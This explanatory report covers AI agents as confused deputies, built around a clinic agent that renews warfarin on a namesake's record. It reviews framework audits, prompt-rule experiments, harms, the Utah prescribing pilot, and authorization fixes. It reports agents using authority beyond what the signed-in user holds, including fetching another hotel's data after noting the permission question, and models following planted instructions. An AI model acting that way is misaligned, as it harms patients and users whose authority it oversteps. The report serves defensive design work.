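The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. They could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging notes.

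The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare wanted it to collect usage statistics in a file there called STAT, so staff gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. The customer had no permission to write to BILL, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the notes overwrote the billing records.

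Hardy asked who was to blame, since the code that wrote the debugging notes was correct when written and became wrong only when someone else gave the compiler access to SYSX. Making the compiler refuse the name BILL would not have been enough, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people were allowed to write there. A list of forbidden patient numbers would fail at a clinic for a similar reason, since each number is the correct one for some patient.

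Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them separate. It should have used its own permission for the statistics and the customer's permission for the debugging notes. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which authority to use, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit the program to write to it. With capabilities, customers could only hand over files they were allowed to change. At Maria's clinic, the model supplied the identifier and the service account supplied the permission, but nothing linked the two.

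### A deputy that nobody deceived

Maria asked for her own medicine in her own name and supplied no number, and the agent picked the wrong record without any help from an attacker. This differs from the usual description of a confused deputy in security writing, where the deputy is the victim of manipulation. At Tymshare, for example, a customer supplied the name of the billing file.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy as occurring when a user who lacks a privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. This definition doesn't require deception. Maria had no right to change the other woman's record, but the agent did, and her request led the agent to change it.

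This definition is too broad, though. Tymshare's customers had no right to write to the statistics file either, yet the compiler wrote to it on each of their runs, as the company intended. Patients can't write their own prescriptions, but an agent that files an approved renewal on the right record isn't a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) adds the missing condition that the agent used its own permissions when it should have acted within the user's. For a renewal, the relevant permission is Maria's right to request her own medicine.

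Because no attacker is involved, software that scans messages and documents for malicious instructions would not prevent this error at a clinic. Baig and colleagues' definition of a "stochastic deputy" includes susceptibility to planted instructions, but two other parts of it are enough to explain Maria's case: the agent holds more authority than the request needs, and nothing guarantees that it will use that authority correctly.

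### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

The comparison with the signed-in person takes only a few lines of code, but a developer has to know that it is missing. Agents usually run on a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the functions that carry them out. In June 2026, David Mellafe Zuvic audited such frameworks to see whether they make such a comparison by default.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked for a fixed rule that checks the actual values in each call before it runs and refuses the call if anything is wrong or unclear.

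All three let developers limit which tools an agent has, and none of them had such a rule by default:

| Software | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, usually, that its input has the right form | Whether these values are permitted |
| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | Whether these values are permitted |
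| Stripe Agent Toolkit | That the developer enabled this kind of action and the Stripe key allows it | Whether this customer and this amount are permitted |

Giving an agent a `create_prescription` tool permits it to write prescriptions in general. Authorizing a particular call means deciding whether the agent may write this prescription, for patient 48231, while Maria is signed in. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) makes a similar point about networks, where a rule that lets an agent reach a payment service does not determine which payments it may make.

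Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a simulated merchant account. LangChain's normal code changed the payout account without the merchant's approval. A separate program, ScopeGate, refused the identical call because the new account was not on a list the operator had set in advance. Mellafe Zuvic wrote ScopeGate, so its good results deserve some caution. The audit also covers only default settings and published code, not any checks Stripe may run on its own servers. Developers can add their own checks to all three, and many presumably do.

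In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached much the same conclusion about a partly different group of frameworks. They ran LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorization in any of the three. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, did somewhat better because its rules restrict each credential to one server, but that doesn't help if that server holds every patient's record. Both work for a company that sells a product to fill this gap, but their findings about the frameworks are easy to check.

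The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant in 2026 to demonstrate the gap. Patients had to sign in, so the application knew who each one was. But the tool that fetched medical histories took a patient ID from the model and returned the matching record without checking the ID against the session. Quarkslab's fix was either to add that check inside the tool or to have the tool take the ID from the session instead of as an argument. Either version would have stopped Maria's order, but it would also stop a daughter from renewing her father's tablets, so both suit only tools that patients use for themselves.

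Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* describes how attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant in 2026. Another part of the system should have confirmed that an email address belonged to the account, but that check never ran. The article suggests that human support workers would have noticed something odd, and that companies often rely on this kind of judgement without writing it into software. Maria's clinic did something similar when it put an agent built for telephone staff, who could ask a caller for more details, behind a chat window.

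### A rule in the prompt

A developer might object that the comparison needs no new code, because they can instruct the agent in the prompt to serve only the signed-in user.

Such rules can work well. Baig and colleagues gave agents a tool that took a hotel ID as an argument. The person using the agent was allowed to see data from several hotels but was working in one. The researchers then asked for another hotel's data in ways that sounded like ordinary business. Without a rule, agents tried to fetch the data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it every time. Several agents raised the question of permission but fetched the data anyway. With a rule in the prompt, agents fetched it in none of 33 trials.

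Zero failures in 33 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Baig and colleagues report. Fifteen of those trials used GPT-5.6 models, which had refused every such request even without the rule, so the useful evidence is Claude's drop from 18 failures in 18 trials to 0 in 18. The same formula gives an upper limit of about 18% for that result. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 38,000 trials without a failure.

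In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect when they tested whether models add arguments that a tool's description doesn't include. The rate fell from 0.93% to 0.60% with a stricter prompt, but there were only about six such cases across all 768 tests, so the difference could easily be chance. The tests would not have counted a wrong patient number in the proper field.

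A more basic problem is that the rule addresses disobedience, but Maria's agent was mistaken about which account was hers. It had told her "I found your account", so it would have followed a rule to serve only the signed-in patient by writing the order for 48231. The prompt line that Zhao and colleagues tested, which limits the agent to what the user's words authorize, would have had a better chance of preventing the error, since it sharply reduced guessing when the agent could see a count of two. But it also made agents less willing to act when only one record fitted.

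The objection holds if the prompt contains Maria's actual number. An agent that reads "The signed-in patient is 48213" doesn't need to search by name and will very probably copy the number correctly. This would be a real improvement at the clinic. But the server would still accept any other number the agent wrote, so Surapani and colleagues treat instructions to the model as a first filter and leave the final decision to separate software.

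### More accurate models

Models may now choose the right patient so reliably that the missing comparison no longer matters. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the newest models never acted on one of two matches when their input showed that there were two. Current models also almost always find a number in a clean list.

But the models acted in at least 93% of runs when the search hid the second match. A model's accuracy depends on what its tools return, and a clinic can't assume that every tool is well designed. Accuracy also varies between models. In the hotel experiment's trials without a rule, Claude always fetched the other hotel's data and the GPT-5.6 models never did, so a clinic that switched models would have to measure accuracy again.

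Clinics may not choose the best models, either. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of whether 27 models follow harmful instructions planted in what they read. The 12 cheaper models, which suit high volumes of work, attempted a forbidden action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 leading models. This gap is a reason not to assume that a leading model's results apply to a cheaper one, although following a planted instruction is a different fault from naming the wrong patient.

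Suppose an agent names the right patient 9,999 times in 10,000. At 200 requests a day, it would name the wrong one about every 50 days. That may be better than the clinic's receptionists do, which would be a good reason to use the agent. The comparison is still worth including because it adds almost no time. Dantuluri and Sundi measured their own, more complicated authorization check at about 2.6 millionths of a second per call on a laptop.

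### Features that need many patients

An agent that could open only one fixed patient record would be useless for some tasks. A receptionist's agent has to find the record of whichever patient is on the phone. A nurse may ask about twenty patients in a morning, a daughter may manage her father's medicines, and an overnight job may look for everyone who is due a blood test.

The objection is right about the agent as a whole, which serves hundreds of patients a day, but it doesn't show that every conversation needs the same access. Maria's conversation concerns only Maria. Surapani and colleagues distinguish several places where a developer can limit an agent, including the list of tools, the values in each call, the data returned, and the authority that one agent passes to another. The clinic could keep every tool and still restrict each chat to one patient number.

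Dantuluri and Sundi compared general and task-specific credentials in a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions, where an attacker controlled an agent to which another agent had assigned part of a task. With a general credential, the compromised agent could perform all 8,100 actions, compared with an average of 1.5 when its credential covered only the task. That average did not depend on the size of the system. The result follows almost directly from how they set up the credentials, so it is more an illustration than a discovery, but it is useful for a growing hospital, where a general credential covers more patients every year.

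The objection is stronger for the nurse and the receptionist. If a nurse may open all twenty records, checking the nurse's permissions won't catch a wrong number that belongs to any of the twenty. Asking the nurse to approve every step only partly solves this, because, as Surapani and colleagues warn, people tire of such requests and start granting broad approvals in advance.

### Logs that name only the service account

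A clinic might accept some wrong orders if it could find them in its logs and correct them. How well this works depends on what the logs contain.

IHE, which publishes guides to using health-data standards, explains in *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* how to build an audit log entry from the credential sent with a request. The entry's user field comes from the part of the credential that identifies its subject, and a separate field records the program. When a program requests a service account's credential under HL7's rules, it sends four pieces of information, none of which identifies a user. IHE's sample entry for a document created by an automated job lists the sending machine, the receiving server and the patient, and marks neither machine as the requester.

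An entry like this for Maria's order would include the time, the agent's account, the creation of a medication order, and patient 48231. It would not show that Maria made the request or that the order was meant for her. In some countries, patients can ask for a list of disclosures from their records. If the agent had also shown Maria the other woman's results, that woman's list might show the clinic's software as the recipient rather than Maria.

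*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes that if the agent uses a person's own login instead, the log can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that identify both, so that each log entry shows who authorized the action and which agent carried it out. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues still listed the link between an agent's actions and a human's authorization as an open question.

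Logs can help trace the error if the clinic plans for it. IHE recommends recording a request's label, called an X-Request-Id, so that investigators can match entries from different systems. If the portal stored the same label with Maria's session, someone could trace the order for 48231 back to her chat in minutes. That would be enough for a mistake that is easy to reverse, such as an appointment reminder sent to the wrong patient.

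A prescription is harder to take back, because the pharmacy may hand over the tablets the same afternoon. An order for the right drug at an ordinary dose also gives no one a reason to suspect an error and look for it. If the clinic can have software search the matched logs every night for orders whose patient differs from the one who signed in, it can make the same check when the agent sends the order, because it already has both patient numbers then.

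## From the wrong record to patient harm

The order on record 48231 can harm two women. The second Maria Gonzalez may take a drug meant for the first, who may go without it. A false entry also stays on the second Maria's record, where later clinicians will rely on it. Either woman may also learn something private about the other.

There appears to be no published case of a patient injured because an AI agent named the wrong person. This is weak reassurance, because few agents renew prescriptions yet, and in the best-documented programme doctors were still approving every renewal months after it began. The error also looks like an ordinary clerical mix-up unless someone compares the order with the original request. The best evidence about the harm comes from what doctors know about the drug, mix-ups that people make, and a case in which software put a false diagnosis on a real patient's record.

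### Taking someone else's warfarin

Warfarin slows clotting by interfering with vitamin K, which the liver needs to make several clotting proteins. The proteins already in the blood last for days, so the second Maria would notice nothing after her first tablets. The effect would build up over about a week.

The right dose varies several-fold from person to person. Doctors find it with a blood test called the INR, which compares how long a patient's blood takes to clot with the normal time. Without warfarin the INR is about 1, and with it the usual target is 2 to 3. A doctor who starts a patient on warfarin normally repeats the test every few days until the result settles. No doctor decided to start the second Maria on warfarin, so nobody has booked those tests.

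A daily dose of 3 mg of warfarin suits the first Maria. It might do very little for the second Maria, or it might push her INR well above 3, especially if she is old or frail or has liver disease. Over-the-counter aspirin or ibuprofen would add to the danger. She might bruise easily or have nosebleeds, and a doctor who heard about these could work out the cause. The worst outcomes are bleeding in the gut and bleeding in the brain. Even a minor fall can cause bleeding in the brain while she is taking warfarin. If she is pregnant, the drug can also harm the fetus.

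Most people who took 3 mg a day for a few weeks would probably not bleed seriously. But the order and its repeats supply 84 tablets, so the patient could take them for twelve weeks without an INR test. If someone discovers the mistake early, she can stop the tablets and the effect will wear off within days. Doctors can speed this up with vitamin K.

The danger depends heavily on the drug. A misdirected hay fever tablet would hardly matter, while misdirected insulin could kill within a day.

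### Going without

The first Maria has a few tablets left and a message that more are on the way. After her last dose, her protection against clots will fade over several days. The danger depends on why she takes warfarin. Many patients take it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. These clots can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. A patient with a mechanical heart valve is in more danger, because a clot can block the valve itself.

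Suppose Maria has atrial fibrillation, her risk of a stroke without treatment is 5% a year, and warfarin cuts that risk by two-thirds. These values are plausible for such a patient. Her stroke risk is then about 1 in 3,000 for a week on warfarin and about 1 in 1,000 for a week without it, so each missed week adds a risk of about 1 in 1,600. The added risk is small if she phones the clinic after three days. It is much larger for a patient who trusts the message and waits a month, and it adds up across patients if a clinic's agent makes the same mistake many times.

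A refused renewal can do this harm too. If a safeguard blocks a correct order and nobody follows it up, Maria still runs out of tablets. But she would know from the refusal that she had to look for them elsewhere, which the agent told her not to do.

### A false entry that others act on

Even if the second Maria throws the tablets away, warfarin stays on her list of current medicines. A surgeon who reads it may postpone her operation. If she has a stroke, the emergency team may hold back a clot-dissolving drug until a blood test shows that her clotting is normal, and brain tissue dies while they wait. A doctor may also infer a heart condition from the prescription and add it to her history, and the false diagnosis would look like independent evidence that she needs the drug.

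In London in the summer of 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening because his medical record wrongly listed diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the record, and they looked through the notes together. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, had written a summary of the visit that described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed medicines with their doses.

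Nobody has shown that these details belonged to another patient. The summary listed the hospital as "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road". Neither exists, so the model probably invented the rest as well. The case is therefore evidence about what happens after a false entry, not about mistaken identity. The diagnosis reached the screening programme, which sent the invitation, and nobody before then asked whether the man had diabetes.

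A person had also been checking Annie's work, but according to the NHS, the staff member noticed problems in the draft, was distracted, and saved the original version by mistake. The notes carried a label showing that AI had generated them, and the patient was sitting beside the nurse and could contradict them. A clinician reading record 48231 would have neither advantage.

Correcting the clinic's record would not be enough either. The pharmacy keeps its own history, and any hospital that has already copied the medicines list may too, so someone has to find each copy.

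### What the wrong person learns

The second Maria learns very little about the first from the tablets, which are labelled with her own name. More private information would leak in the other direction if the conversation continued, because the agent now treats 48231 as the record of the woman in the chat. If she asks which other medicines she takes, or when her next appointment is, it will read out her namesake's details.

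In the shop test described earlier, agents leaked details far more often than they changed the wrong account. A clinic should probably expect the same, because patients ask questions more often than they place orders. A leak is also permanent, because the clinic can cancel an order but can't make a neighbour forget that someone takes medicine for HIV or has had a pregnancy test.

### How often people make the same mistake

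Doctors also write orders for the wrong patient, often because they have two charts open or two patients with similar names. Hospitals can count some of these errors automatically by using software to search their logs for retract-and-reorder events. For example, a doctor orders warfarin for one patient, cancels the order within ten minutes, and orders warfarin for a different patient within the next ten minutes. The first order was probably a mistake.

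Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, give counts for one large health system in 2018, including orders that clinicians cancelled within 30 minutes:

| Orders | Total | Wrong-patient events | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medication | 5,462,029 | 5,764 | About 1 in 950 |
| Other | 15,939,957 | 5,773 | About 1 in 2,760 |
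| All | 21,401,986 | 11,537 | About 1 in 1,860 |

Every event in the table is a near miss, because the clinician noticed and corrected the order before it reached the patient. The counts therefore don't show how many wrong-patient orders went unnoticed, or what share of those caused harm. Some events may also be false alarms, for example when a doctor changed their mind about both patients. Earlier researchers phoned clinicians soon after the events and found the measure reliable enough for US safety bodies to recommend it.

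The measure would work badly for agents. Its search leaves out orders that computers create, so a hospital might not count an agent's orders. Even if it did, the pattern appears only when whoever placed the order notices the mistake within minutes. A doctor who has just ordered for the wrong patient still has that patient's name and age on the screen, and perhaps a photograph. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) reports 40% lower odds of such an event at one children's hospital system when the record had a photo, although this doesn't prove that the photos were the cause. Maria's agent received a success code and moved on. If a hospital let agents place its orders, its measured rate of wrong-patient orders could fall while the true rate rose.

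Small clinics mix up patients too. In *Final-year medical students’ reflections on types of significant events in primary care*, students reported that such mix-ups were common where patients had similar names, and led to patients getting the wrong medicine. One student described two people with the same name at a clinic for long-term illness. Both had high blood pressure, but only one had schizophrenia. These are recollections, so they don't give a rate, but they show that a case like Maria's can happen without an AI agent.

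Most figures for pharmacy errors cover every kind of error. *Impact of Dispensing Services in an Independent Community Pharmacy* cites a US study that found about four errors a day in a pharmacy filling 250 prescriptions, a rate of 1.6%, and 6.5% of those errors were clinically significant. It also cites a study from England and Wales that found 4 errors per 10,000 items, or 0.04%, plus 22 near misses. Much of this fortyfold gap may come from how researchers define and look for errors. *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020* notes that earlier studies put the rate between below 1% and 55%, depending partly on definitions and methods. The most common mistakes in those studies were the wrong strength, the wrong medicine and the wrong quantity, so handing medicine to the wrong person probably accounts for a minority of errors.

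Maria's case would not appear in these pharmacy figures, because a dispensing error is a departure from the prescription and her pharmacy followed the prescription exactly. Pharmacy staff catch most of their own mistakes (22 near misses for every 4 errors in England and Wales) by comparing the tablets and the label with the prescription. In Maria's case all three match, so this check would not reveal the error.

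### What later checks can catch

A later check can catch Maria's order only if it draws on information from somewhere other than the order itself.

| Check | What it compares | Can it catch the order? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction screening | Warfarin with the other medicines on record 48231 | By luck |
| Pharmacist's review | The order with the customer's past prescriptions | Yes, if the pharmacist looks or asks |
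| Label | The tablets with the order | No |
| Name and date of birth at collection | The customer with the order | No |
| The second Maria | The tablets with what her doctor has told her | Yes, if she asks |
| The first Maria | The agent's promise with what arrives | It can reveal a missing renewal, but not where it went |

Interaction screening might flag the order if the second Maria already takes something that reacts badly with warfarin. But the alert would be about the interaction, so a busy clinician could lower the dose or book a blood test, still believing that she needs the drug. If she takes no other medicines, the screening won't flag the order, so it protects healthy patients least.

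A pharmacist is more likely to catch the error if they notice that the customer has not had warfarin from that pharmacy before, although patients do change pharmacies. Asking about her last INR result would settle the matter quickly, because a woman who has never heard of the test is very unlikely to be on long-term warfarin. Blood pressure tablets and antidepressants often have no equivalent question, and a first prescription for either looks ordinary.

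The second Maria knows that no doctor ever discussed warfarin with her, a fact that no computer in the chain has recorded, but she may not act on it. The man in London wondered whether he had an undiagnosed condition before he decided that the letter must be a mistake. Patients who take ten medicines, or who usually do what the clinic tells them, may well never ask. A label that gave the reason for the drug, such as "to prevent stroke from your irregular heartbeat", would make the mistake much easier to spot.

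### A million renewals

Suppose agents with access to every record handle a million renewals, and 1 in 10,000 goes to the wrong patient. The number of people who end up taking someone else's medicine is

H = N × e × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃)

where N is the number of renewals, e is the error rate, and each c is the share of misdirected orders that one later check catches. Suppose screening software catches 5%, pharmacists 20% and the recipients themselves 40%. The label and the identity check at the counter catch none. All of these rates are invented.

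| Stage | Misdirected orders remaining |
| --- | --- |
| After the server accepts them | 100 |
| After interaction screening | 95 |
| After the pharmacist's review | 76 |
| After the recipient's own check | About 46 |

The formula assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful because every check is more likely to catch an unusual drug than a common one. As many as 60 orders would get through if the checks all tended to catch the same ones, and 35 if no two checks ever caught the same order. If 6.5% of the 46 were clinically significant, as in the US pharmacy study, about three people would suffer notable harm. The share could easily be higher for warfarin.

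Doubling the pharmacists' catch rate to 40% would spare about 11 of the 46 people. Halving the agents' error rate would spare about 23, and it would also help the patients who were waiting for their medicine, all 100 of whom start without a renewal. When a pharmacist cancels a strange order for the second Maria, the first Maria still has no tablets unless someone works out who the order was for.

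### Prescription renewal by AI in Utah

The best-documented attempt to let AI renew prescriptions is in Utah, where the company Doctronic began a state-approved pilot in January 2026. The state can suspend some of its rules for companies testing AI products. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start new ones, change doses or handle controlled drugs. About 190 medicines qualified at first, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban but not the older drug warfarin.

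Doctronic defends the service by arguing that patients often go without medicine because renewing it is a nuisance. Its proposal cites estimates that patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed cost US health care $100 billion to $300 billion a year. Only part of that comes from difficult renewals, but that part is a cost to weigh against the risk of errors.

The company checks identity more thoroughly than Maria's clinic did:

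1. The patient creates an account and proves who they are through an outside identity service. Medical Economics (2026) describes this as typically a government ID and a selfie.
2. The patient photographs an old label or pill bottle, and the software matches the name on it to the verified identity.
3. The software looks up the patient's latest prescriptions in Surescripts, a national prescription network.
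4. The AI asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health.

The AI stops if it can't match the names, and passes the case to a doctor if the information conflicts. This design would probably have caught the error in Maria's case. She would have said she had taken warfarin for years, but the prescription history in record 48231 would have shown no warfarin, so the AI would have passed the case to a doctor.

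The same checks would do much less about a false entry that already exists. Suppose an agent elsewhere had wrongly prescribed apixaban to the second Maria, and she now asked Doctronic to renew it. She would pass the first three checks because her ID is genuine, the bottle has her name on it, and the network lists a real prescription. Her best protection would be the question about which condition the drug treats, because she has no condition that calls for it.

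The agreement sets out three phases. Doctors first approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then review every renewal afterwards, and finally review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Doctronic originally needed 250 patients before it could leave the first phase. The state has since tightened this requirement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

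In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months, detailed in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed ones, at least one doctor had judged 97% of the recommendations appropriate. In the 28% of cases where the AI did not recommend renewal, doctors agreed with its caution 69% of the time and called it excessive in the rest. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

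These figures measure clinical agreement and don't show whether the AI had identified the right patient. The doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered, and that judgement can be sound even if the patient never made the request. None of the benchmarks in the agreement counts wrong-patient orders. One benchmark is the share of prescriptions that successfully reach the pharmacy's system, and Maria's order would have counted as a success. Such errors may be very rare in the pilot because of the checks at the start, but this can't be confirmed from the published results.

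About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and rated the known disagreements between the AI and the doctors as minor to moderate.

The state's medical licensing board wanted the pilot stopped. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members complained that they had learned of it only after it started. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor was still approving each renewal and that the office could cancel the pilot at any time.

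The state's answer was reasonable for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later phases, when the AI will send renewals before anyone reviews them. In those phases, the reviewing doctor may find a mistake only after the patient has taken the tablets. Neither letter discusses orders that reach the wrong patient.

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. That had not happened by August, when the pilot was still in its first phase. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, also described a doctor approving every renewal. The pilot's first term ended that month, and public reports don't make clear whether the state has extended it.

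Utah has approved more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one by August AI, which will also renew existing prescriptions after an identity check, and one by Nolla Health, whose app may prescribe acne creams to people who have never had them. With a first prescription, the lack of an earlier order can't alert anyone to a mix-up, because nobody expects to find one, though the potential harm from acne creams is low.

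### Who answers for the harm

If the second Maria bled, several parties could blame one another. The first Maria's doctor approved a renewal for the right patient. The developer reused a lookup tool built for telephone staff, the clinic gave the agent access to every record, and the pharmacy filled the order as written.

Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, argued in JAMA Health Forum that the contract for the Utah pilot is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

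The contract preserves every legal remedy an injured person would otherwise have against the company. According to the state's FAQ, each prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, and companies must have malpractice cover for AI errors or insure themselves. An injured patient can therefore sue, but neither document establishes who would lose.

In its FAQ, the state says that the doctors named as prescribers are responsible for what the AI does and that their licensing standards are unchanged. But in the Doctronic agreement, it promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Both statements can hold, because a patient's lawsuit is separate from state discipline, but the doctor's name is then a weaker guarantee of scrutiny than a patient might assume. Mello's concern seems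 to have had some basis, because FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* lists clearer liability terms among the state's additions to the August AI pilot.

In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which defends clinicians against negligence claims, warned in June 2026 that product liability law does not clearly treat AI systems as products. An injured patient would therefore usually have to claim against the clinician or the NHS, even if a supplier's software caused the error.

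The second Maria would have to prove what went wrong no matter whom the law holds responsible, and the evidence is in another patient's chat. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every AI decision and keep the logs available for review. At Maria's clinic, her lawyer would have to know that the other conversation existed before asking for it.

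## Tying the call to the signed-in person

Maria's clinic could have used the patient number from her session, 48213, in three ways. The application could fill in the number itself, the record server could require a credential limited to Maria's record, or a separate program could check each call before it reaches the server. Each option removes a different one of the four conditions that allowed the error.

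### Filling in the patient number from the session

The simplest remedy is to have the application, rather than the model, supply the user's ID number. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* recommends this for user IDs and similar values because letting the model control them may create a security risk. It also shows how to hide an argument from the model while keeping it in the tool.

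At Maria's clinic, a renewal tool written in the ordinary way might begin like this:

```
@tool
def renew_prescription(medicine: str, patient_id: str):
    """Renew a prescription that a doctor has approved."""
```

From this, the framework produces the description that the model receives. In simplified form, it asks for two values:

```
{"name": "renew_prescription",
 "parameters": {"medicine": "string",
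                "patient_id": "string"}}
```

The developer then marks the patient number as a value that the application will supply:

```
@tool
def renew_prescription(
        medicine: str,
        patient_id: Annotated[str, InjectedToolArg]):
    """Renew a prescription that a doctor has approved."""
```

The tool still needs a patient number to run, but the description no longer mentions one:

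```
{"name": "renew_prescription",
 "parameters": {"medicine": "string"}}
```

When Maria asks for her warfarin, the model writes a call that contains only the medicine. The application adds her patient ID, 48213, from her session and runs the tool, which puts the order on her record. The agent has no reason to search by name, so it doesn't retrieve the other Maria Gonzalez's record. Models occasionally add arguments they were not offered, but if the model adds a `patient_id`, code like LangChain's overwrites it.

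The service account can still write to every record, so this protection depends on the clinic's code. If the developer fixes the renewal tool but leaves the name search and a laboratory tool that accepts any patient number, the agent could renew the right woman's warfarin and then read her the other woman's blood test. The developer has to hide the patient number in every tool and remove the name search from the portal's agent.

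The application also has to take the number from the right conversation. The example in LangChain's guide keeps the user's ID in a variable that the whole program shares. This is harmless in a demonstration with one user, but at a clinic one conversation could pick up an ID that another has just stored. In newer documentation, LangChain recommends passing the user's ID each time the application starts the agent, instead of using shared variables, so that the tool reads the ID from that run alone.

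A clinic can keep the model from supplying other prescription details as well as the patient number. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, published in November 2026, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes an agent that files requests for access to office software. Once a manager has approved a request, a separate service reads the details from the approval record and ignores anything the agent writes. Maria's portal already finds her doctor's approval under 48213. Its renewal tool could accept only a reference to that approval, and ordinary software could copy the patient, drug, dose and repeats into the order. The model might still choose the wrong one of Maria's approvals, but it could not change the patient or the dose.

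### A token that names Maria and the agent

A delegated token moves the check to the record server, which can then refuse access to the wrong record even if the clinic's application requests it. Applications usually obtain such a token through OAuth, a family of web standards for giving software limited access to someone's account. An authorization server checks sign-ins and issues tokens, which other servers accept as credentials.

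Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program can trade a person's token for a new one that names both the person and the program. For Maria's renewal, the exchange would go like this:

1. Maria signs in, and the authorization server gives the portal a token for her. Its `sub` field, short for subject, names Maria. Its `may_act` field names the clinic's agent as a party that may act for her.
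2. The agent's application holds a token of its own, whose `sub` field names the agent.
3. The application sends both tokens to the authorization server, Maria's as the `subject_token` and the agent's as the `actor_token`. It also names the service it wants to use and the permission it needs.
4. The authorization server validates both tokens and checks the agent against the `may_act` field.
5. It issues a new token for the record server.
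6. The application attaches the new token to Maria's order, in place of the service account's credential.

The language model takes no part in this and never receives a token. The new one might contain:

```
{"iss": "clinic-login",
 "aud": "clinic-records",
 "exp": 1796119500,
 "scope": "patient/MedicationRequest.c",
 "sub": "portal-user-7702",
 "act": {"sub": "renewal-agent"}}
```

The `iss` field identifies the token's issuer, and `aud` identifies the server that should accept the token. The token expires at the time in `exp`, here 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. The `sub` field identifies Maria's portal account, and `act`, short for actor, identifies the agent.

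If the application sends only Maria's token, the new token has no `act` field, and the record server can't distinguish the agent from Maria. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and call it delegation when the token names both. Delegation gives the clinic the log entry it lacked. But the authorization server's policy determines whether it issues a token naming both, so the clinic has to configure it to do so.

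The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so the agent's token may keep working after Maria signs out, until it expires. The new token lasts a minute in one of Jones and colleagues' examples and an hour in others. A minute should be plenty of time to file one renewal.

### Limiting the token to one record

The `sub` field tells the record server whose authority the agent is using, but not which records that authority covers. Jones and colleagues leave this to each organisation. For health records, HL7's `patient/` scopes fill the gap, because the server returns the id of one patient alongside the token:

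```
{"access_token": "...",
 "scope": "patient/MedicationRequest.c",
 "patient": "48213"}
```

If the agent now writes `Patient/48231` in the order, the record server compares it with 48213 and rejects the order, typically with the error code `403 Forbidden`.

A scope never gives the agent more rights than the person has, and patients can't write their own prescriptions. A server that applied Maria's ordinary permissions would also refuse the correct order, and HL7 warns developers to expect such refusals even when the scope seems to allow the write. To let the order through, the clinic could give patients a narrow right to file a renewal that a doctor has approved, or the agent could submit a request that the clinic's own software turns into an order.

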